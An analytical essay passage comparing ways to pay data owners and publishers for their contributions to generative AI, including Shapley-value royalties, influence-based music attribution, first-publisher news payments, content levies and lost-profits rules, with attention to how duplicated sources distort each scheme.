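The cost of producing data matters for the existing sources too. Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy argue in *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* that leave-one-out and Shapley values make poor payments because owners have private costs of collecting and sharing data. If A, B and C each spent 25 on covering the same hearing and each receives a Shapley payment of 20, all three lose money. If one of them stops, the other two get 30 each and make a profit. The rule therefore supports two reporters where the model needs one. Readers may benefit from the second account, but the model's utility doesn't measure that benefit.

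### News facts that dozens of outlets report

The best evidence on how these choices work in practice comes from news. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) tested payment rules on a chatbot's answers to 1,974 real search queries about the war between Iran and the United States. Its system covers articles the chatbot retrieves while answering, not articles in its training data. This makes attribution much easier, because the chatbot can list the facts it used.

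A language model first split each article into short statements, called blocks. Each block records either an event or a comment about one. The system then merged blocks with the same meaning and stored the name of every publisher that carried them, with the time of publication. An answer cited about 11 blocks on average, and the researchers divided one unit of value among the publishers of those blocks in three ways:

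- Equal division splits a block's value evenly among all its publishers.
- The first-publisher rule gives the whole value to whoever published the block earliest.
- The "completer" rule uses the Shapley value but treats an incomplete answer as worthless.

If fifty outlets report the same fact, equal division gives each outlet 2% of the fact's value, and the first-publisher rule gives one outlet all of it. The completer rule mostly pays publishers that have exclusive content. In the four-source example, if an answer needed both facts, D would earn 75 of the 100 points and A, B and C would earn about 8.3 each.

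| Result | Equal division | First publisher | Completer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of money going to premium publishers | 41.9% | 46.3–49.6% | 49.6% |
| Share going to the 50 highest-paid publishers | 50.1% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| Contributing publishers that get nothing | 0% | 34.6% | 12.3% |

"Premium" here means 137 established outlets with large newsgathering operations. They do better under the first-publisher rule because other outlets often pick up their stories. A cited news event had 35.1 publishers on average and a cited comment had 5.6, so equal division dilutes payment for reporting much more than for opinion. But a third of the contributing publishers would earn nothing under the first-publisher rule, and Mobius and colleagues point out that these publishers would have no reason to join the market.

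The first-publisher rule also depends on good timestamps, and only 33.3% of the premium publishers' pages had an exact publication time. One specialised information site rose from 95th place under equal division to 4th under the first-publisher rule, where it received 3.7% of all the money. The researchers doubt it published those stories first and suspect its recorded times were too early.

Within the pages retrieved for a single query, 86.2% of the cited blocks seemed to have only one publisher, and payouts were nearly the same under every rule. In the full index, only 27.2% of the cited blocks did. A developer who has not searched widely for copies could therefore miss the overlap and wrongly conclude that the choice of rule hardly matters.

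### Royalties based on the Shapley value

For generated works, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose sharing the revenue from each output among copyright owners. They measure how much more likely a model is to produce the output after training on a group of owners' data:

v(S) = log [p(x; S) / p(x; ∅)],

where x is the output, p(x; S) is its probability under a model trained on the data of the owners in S, and p(x; ∅) is its probability under a baseline model without any of the owners' data. Each owner's royalty share is its Shapley value divided by the sum of all the owners' Shapley values, with negative values counted as zero.

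To test this, the researchers fine-tuned image models on different combinations of works by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, and on the logos of four brands. An owner's share was highest when the output resembled that owner's work. They also fine-tuned a language model on five collections of text. For a medical abstract, the collection of medical abstracts had the highest value, and a collection of medical papers also scored well.

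Wang and colleagues chose the Shapley value partly because leave-one-out scores could leave owners of nearly identical data without royalties. They did not test their own method on near-identical works, though the two medical collections are close to that case. They acknowledge that an owner could raise its share by submitting copies, and leave this problem for future work. Existing defences may not help, because they protect the Shapley values themselves, while royalties depend on the ratios between those values.

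Another drawback of ratios is that they don't show how much the owners contributed in total. When the researchers asked for a Coca-Cola logo, which none of the four brands had supplied, the four shares were almost equal. The researchers find this reassuring because no brand gets an unfair advantage. But if the developer pays a fixed royalty on every output, the four companies would divide the money for a logo to which they contributed next to nothing. The payment should shrink when the owners' combined contribution is small.

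Wang and colleagues suggest setting the developer's own share by adding the developer to the calculation as a player without whom no model exists. They don't work through what happens when sources overlap, but the four-source example shows that overlap favours the developer. D and the developer are both essential to D's fact, so they get 20 points each. For the shared fact, the developer needs only one of A, B and C, so it gets 45 of the 60 points and they get 5 each. If fifty outlets carried the fact, the developer would keep 98% of its value. This split reflects the sources' bargaining power reasonably well, but sources hoping for a larger share than the market would give them should not accept the formula.

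### Royalties based on estimated influence

*Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a royalty system for generated music called *Generative Content ID*, after the YouTube system that finds copyrighted songs in uploaded videos and passes revenue to their owners. A generated song rarely contains a recognisable recording, so the system scores each training piece by how much leaving it out of training would change the probability of the generated piece. It estimates this change from gradients, without retraining the model.

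The researchers tested the estimates on a model trained on classical piano music and another trained on transcriptions of pop songs. They removed random sets of training pieces, retrained the models, and compared the results with the summed scores of the removed pieces. The better of two estimation methods, LoGra, had average rank correlations of 0.35 for piano and 0.41 for pop. Three measures of musical similarity had correlations of 0.07 or less on the pop songs. The similarity measures identified some of the most influential pieces but not others that sounded unlike the output, so paying by similarity alone would leave the creators of those pieces with nothing.

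This test is a weak check on how a method handles redundancy, because a random set will rarely contain every copy of a song that has many copies. A method could pass even if its summed scores missed most of the copies' combined effect. The system has no special handling for near-identical works, and its basic measure scores each of them close to zero.

The owners' earnings would then depend on how the platform turns scores into money. Deng and colleagues simulated payments to the K highest-scoring pieces for each of 500 generated songs. The top 1% of training pieces received 59.6% of the royalties with K = 1, but only 2.6% with equal payments to the top 500. The researchers present K as a setting platforms can use to choose between concentrated and widely spread income.

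Owners can also exploit this setting by adding copies. Suppose a platform pays the top ten pieces equally and one owner adds four copies of a song already in the top ten. If the copies rank beside the original, that owner's share rises from 10% to 50%. If the redundancy instead lowers the scores of all five versions, the song may drop off the list and earn nothing. The simulation cannot show which is more likely, because it treats each of 28,000 short extracts as a separate recipient and does not add up the income of each song or owner.

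Zhang proposes a more general version of the idea in *GenAI Systems Should Implement Contribution-Aware Revenue Sharing for Data Providers*, from the machine learning conference ICML 2026. Zhang argues that developers should pay data providers for their measured influence on each output instead of buying one-off licences. For example, if a user generates $10 in revenue and a provider's influence on the output is 20%, the provider receives $2. Zhang also calls for faster ways to estimate influence, payment records that outsiders can audit, and public institutions to enforce the rules.

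No experiment supports the proposal, and it has no rule for near-identical works. The 20% figure depends on the assumption that influence divides into shares that add up to the whole. From $10 for the four sources, leave-one-out would give D $4 and the others nothing, while the Shapley value would give D $4 and A, B and C $2 each. Two auditors using different methods could therefore both confirm that a developer had followed the formula but disagree about who should receive the remaining $6.

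### Music services and Sony AI's method

Several companies already sell attribution services to the music industry. Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* divides them into two groups. Musical AI, Sureel and Soundverse promise to track how much individual songs influenced a model's output. LANDR, Source Audio and Lemonaide offer simpler payment splits, in proportion to how much each owner contributed to the dataset.

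A proportional split is easy to check, but it rewards volume. A label that supplies a song in its original, remastered and live versions could earn three times as much as a label with one version, even if the model learned little from the extra recordings. Influence tracking could in principle avoid this. Independent research provides some evidence that tracking can work better than chance or similarity, but none that it can divide money fairly between versions of a song.

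Cover versions are a particularly hard case. A cover shares its melody and words with the original but is a different recording, and the song and the recording often have different owners. If a model learns a melody from twenty covers, the songwriter has a claim on all of them and each performer has a claim on one. A single influence score for each recording does not separate the songwriter's part from the performer's. Deng and colleagues could not have made this distinction either, because their pop data consist of melodies and chords without recorded sound.

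Sony AI published a new attribution method in 2026 that may handle copies better. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, mention music royalties as a use, although they tested it only on images. Instead of removing training items, they take a copy of the model and train it to forget the generated image while it continues to learn from the training data. They then check which training images the altered model handles worse. The score for each training image is the average, over many samples of noise, of

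(L₂ − L₁) / (|L₂| + |L₁|),

where L₁ is the original model's loss on the image and L₂ is the altered model's loss. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

To test the scores, the researchers removed the 2% of training images that ranked highest for each generated image, retrained the model and generated the image again from the same starting noise. They measured how well this change could be distinguished from the effect of removing random images, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method averaged 0.90, 0.84 and 0.76 on three image collections, against 0.79, 0.76 and 0.72 for the best competing method on each.

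Models retrained without a random 40% of the data produced images very similar to the originals. Most of the training data was therefore replaceable for any given image, but removing the right 2% still made a large difference.

The method may help find every copy of a work in the training data. It removes no training data, so making the model forget the output should raise the loss on all the copies. But each of ten copies might then get a high score, and paying in proportion to the scores would reward duplication. Serrà and colleagues did not test duplicates or covers.

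The method is also slow for routine payments. Analysing a single image takes between 23 and 57 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. Even at the faster speed, a service producing a million images a day would need about 16,000 such processors running around the clock. For their own system, Wang and colleagues suggest calculating shares for a random sample of outputs and applying the averages to the day's revenue. With a sample of a thousand images, 16 processors would be enough. Payments to rarely used sources would then depend on whether the sample happened to include an output they influenced.

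### Payments without attribution

Some payment schemes don't measure influence. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a dispute over pirated books, Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, which Deng and colleagues cite as reportedly the largest payout in US copyright history. The settlement pays a sum for each book. Owners don't have to show that the model learned anything from their book, and it doesn't matter how many other books contain the same facts. This is a sensible way to compensate for unlawful copying, because the wrong was taking the book. But it doesn't price what the book added to the model, and it offers nothing to owners of books that the developer bought legally.

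Other proposals would charge developers continuously. The French AI developer Mistral called for a European content levy in 2026, and Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) sets out a more detailed scheme. Companies that sell access in the EU to AI models trained on publicly available content would pay a percentage of that revenue into a single fund, wherever they had trained the models. Research and the release of open-source models would be exempt until someone sold access to such a model.

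Most of the fund would go to creators and rightsholders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed portion for authors and performers. A fixed share would go to libraries, archives, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects. In return, owners of publicly available content could no longer opt out of training. Those who wanted to keep control could put their work behind a paywall and license it separately. The percentage and the size of the shares are still undecided.

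Open Future argues that individual licences will never reach most of the content that models learn from, because the largest developers make deals with the largest rightsholders. This argument is strong when sources overlap, because a developer has little reason to negotiate with source A if it already has source B's report of the same content. Under a levy, the developer would owe the same amount with or without A's report.

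The levy sets how much the developer pays, but the collecting societies would still have to decide how to divide it, including whether fifty reports of one event deserve fifty payments. Copies also complicate the paywall rule. If a newspaper puts an article behind a paywall and an aggregator republishes it openly, the same text is both inside and outside the scheme. Someone who objects to training on principle would get money instead of the right to refuse, unless they hid their work from most readers by putting it behind a paywall.

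Payments could instead compensate sources for harm, as the economist Joshua Gans's lost-profits proposal would. They would then depend on the damage to a source's market instead of its influence on a model. Redundancy complicates this too. Suppose a chatbot trained on A, B and C takes readers worth 4 from each paper. If the developer had left out A alone, the chatbot could still have answered from the other two reports, and A would still have lost 4. Comparing the two models would therefore put A's loss from training at zero, and likewise for B and C, although together they have lost 12. To avoid this, a lost-profits rule has to compare the actual model with one trained on none of the three.

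### Quotations and pirated copies

The schemes differ most when a document contains someone else's work. The table is based on the assumptions that attribution-based payments go to whoever runs the site where the developer found the text, and that the training data includes both the original and the copy.

| Scheme | Fact reported by fifty outlets | Passage quoted in a news article | Pirated copy of a book |
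|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Nobody | Neither author nor newspaper, for the quoted words | Neither owner nor pirate site |
| Shapley value | Each outlet, a fiftieth | Author and newspaper share the value of the quoted words | Owner and pirate site, equally |
| Originals first | The outlet that the others copied, or all the independent reporters | Author | Owner |
| Flat fee per source | Every outlet, the same fee | Both, a full fee | Both, a full fee |
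| Payment per pirated book, as in *Bartz* | Nobody | Nobody, for a news article | Owner |
| Open Future's fund | Depends on the collecting societies | Depends on the collecting societies | Depends on whether the book counts as publicly available |
| Lost profits | Outlets that lost readers | Whoever lost sales | Owner, for lost sales |

Paying a pirate site is absurd, but sending its share to the owner of the pirated work creates a new problem under the Shapley value. Suppose nine sites pirate A's article and the developer credits all nine copies to A. A then holds ten of the twelve entries that carry the shared fact, so its payment rises from 20 to 50, while B and C drop to 5 each. A newspaper could therefore profit from leaking its own work. To prevent this, the developer would have to credit the owner only once, however many copies it found.

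Quotations require a similar decision about whom to pay. In Mobius and colleagues' index, a quoted remark is a comment block, and the outlets that printed it are paid for it while the speaker gets nothing. That may be reasonable for a politician at a press conference, but a poet would object if a newspaper collected the royalties on a poem it had quoted. The payment system therefore has to record who owns the words as well as who published them.

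### Rightsholders and authors

Even when the right owner is paid, the money may not reach the author. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2025) analysed 73 public data deals and found that most of the value went to aggregators, while the documented royalties for creators rounded to zero. A more accurate attribution score would not change this. If A's publisher owns the rights to everything its reporters write, their contracts determine how much of the 20 they receive, if any.

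Under Open Future's plan, authors would have a guaranteed share and a claim to payment that they could not sign away. Collecting societies could apply the same terms to money from any of the other schemes. The practical difficulty is that a society needs to know who its authors are and where to send the money.

Even payments that reach creators can have unwelcome effects. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells work by two creators alongside images from an AI trained on that work. The creators differ in quality and keep a fixed share of their own sales. If the platform pays nothing for training, it has to keep creators' prices low enough for the weaker creator to make some sales, or she would leave and take her data with her. Once it shares AI revenue with the creators, it no longer needs to protect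 her sales.

For example, suppose the two creators' quality is 0.4 and 0.8, the AI's quality is their average, and creators receive half of the revenue. Taking part costs the weaker creator 0.01. Without payment for training, the platform charges about 0.34 for creators' work, and the weaker creator sells to about 6% of customers and just covers her costs. With payment, the price rises to 0.70 and she sells nothing, but she earns 0.135 from training. She is much better off as a supplier of training data than she was as an artist with customers, but consumers are worse off.

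This result depends on her work adding something to the AI. If it duplicated the other creator's, the platform would lose nothing if she left and would have no reason to protect her sales. An equal split of AI revenue would still pay her, but Luo and colleagues find that a split weighted by contributions to the AI's quality may not be enough to keep a displaced creator on the platform when her data contribute little.

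### When a crude rule is good enough

All the attribution-based schemes cost money to run. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) describes Shapley payments as practical only among a few major data providers, and proposes a simpler scheme that returns some revenue to part of a platform's creators without heavy computation. Wang and colleagues also expect their system to work best with a handful of owners. A model trained on millions of websites has far more data owners than that.

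Suppose the developer can either pay the four sources 25 each or spend part of the 100 on calculating Shapley values and divide the rest accordingly. A, B and C prefer the flat fee even if the calculation is free, because they get 25 each instead of 20. D gets 40% of whatever remains after the calculation, so D prefers the Shapley division only if the calculation costs less than 37.5. If it costs more, all four sources get less than the flat fee.

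A flat fee has a weakness: it pays sources just for being on the list. If 96 copies joined the four sources, each of the hundred would receive 1, and D's payment would fall from 25 to 1. A flat rule therefore needs a reliable way to decide what counts as a separate source. Paying per book is easier to defend than paying per website, because publishing a thousand genuine books is harder than registering a thousand websites.

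A developer could also group the sources that carry the same content, measure each group's effect by removing it, and divide that amount equally among the group's members. For the four sources, this requires measuring three utilities instead of 16. It gives exactly the Shapley payments because the two facts add to utility independently and A, B and C are interchangeable. With real documents the result would be an approximation, and if the search for copies missed one of the three, A, B and C would all go unpaid.
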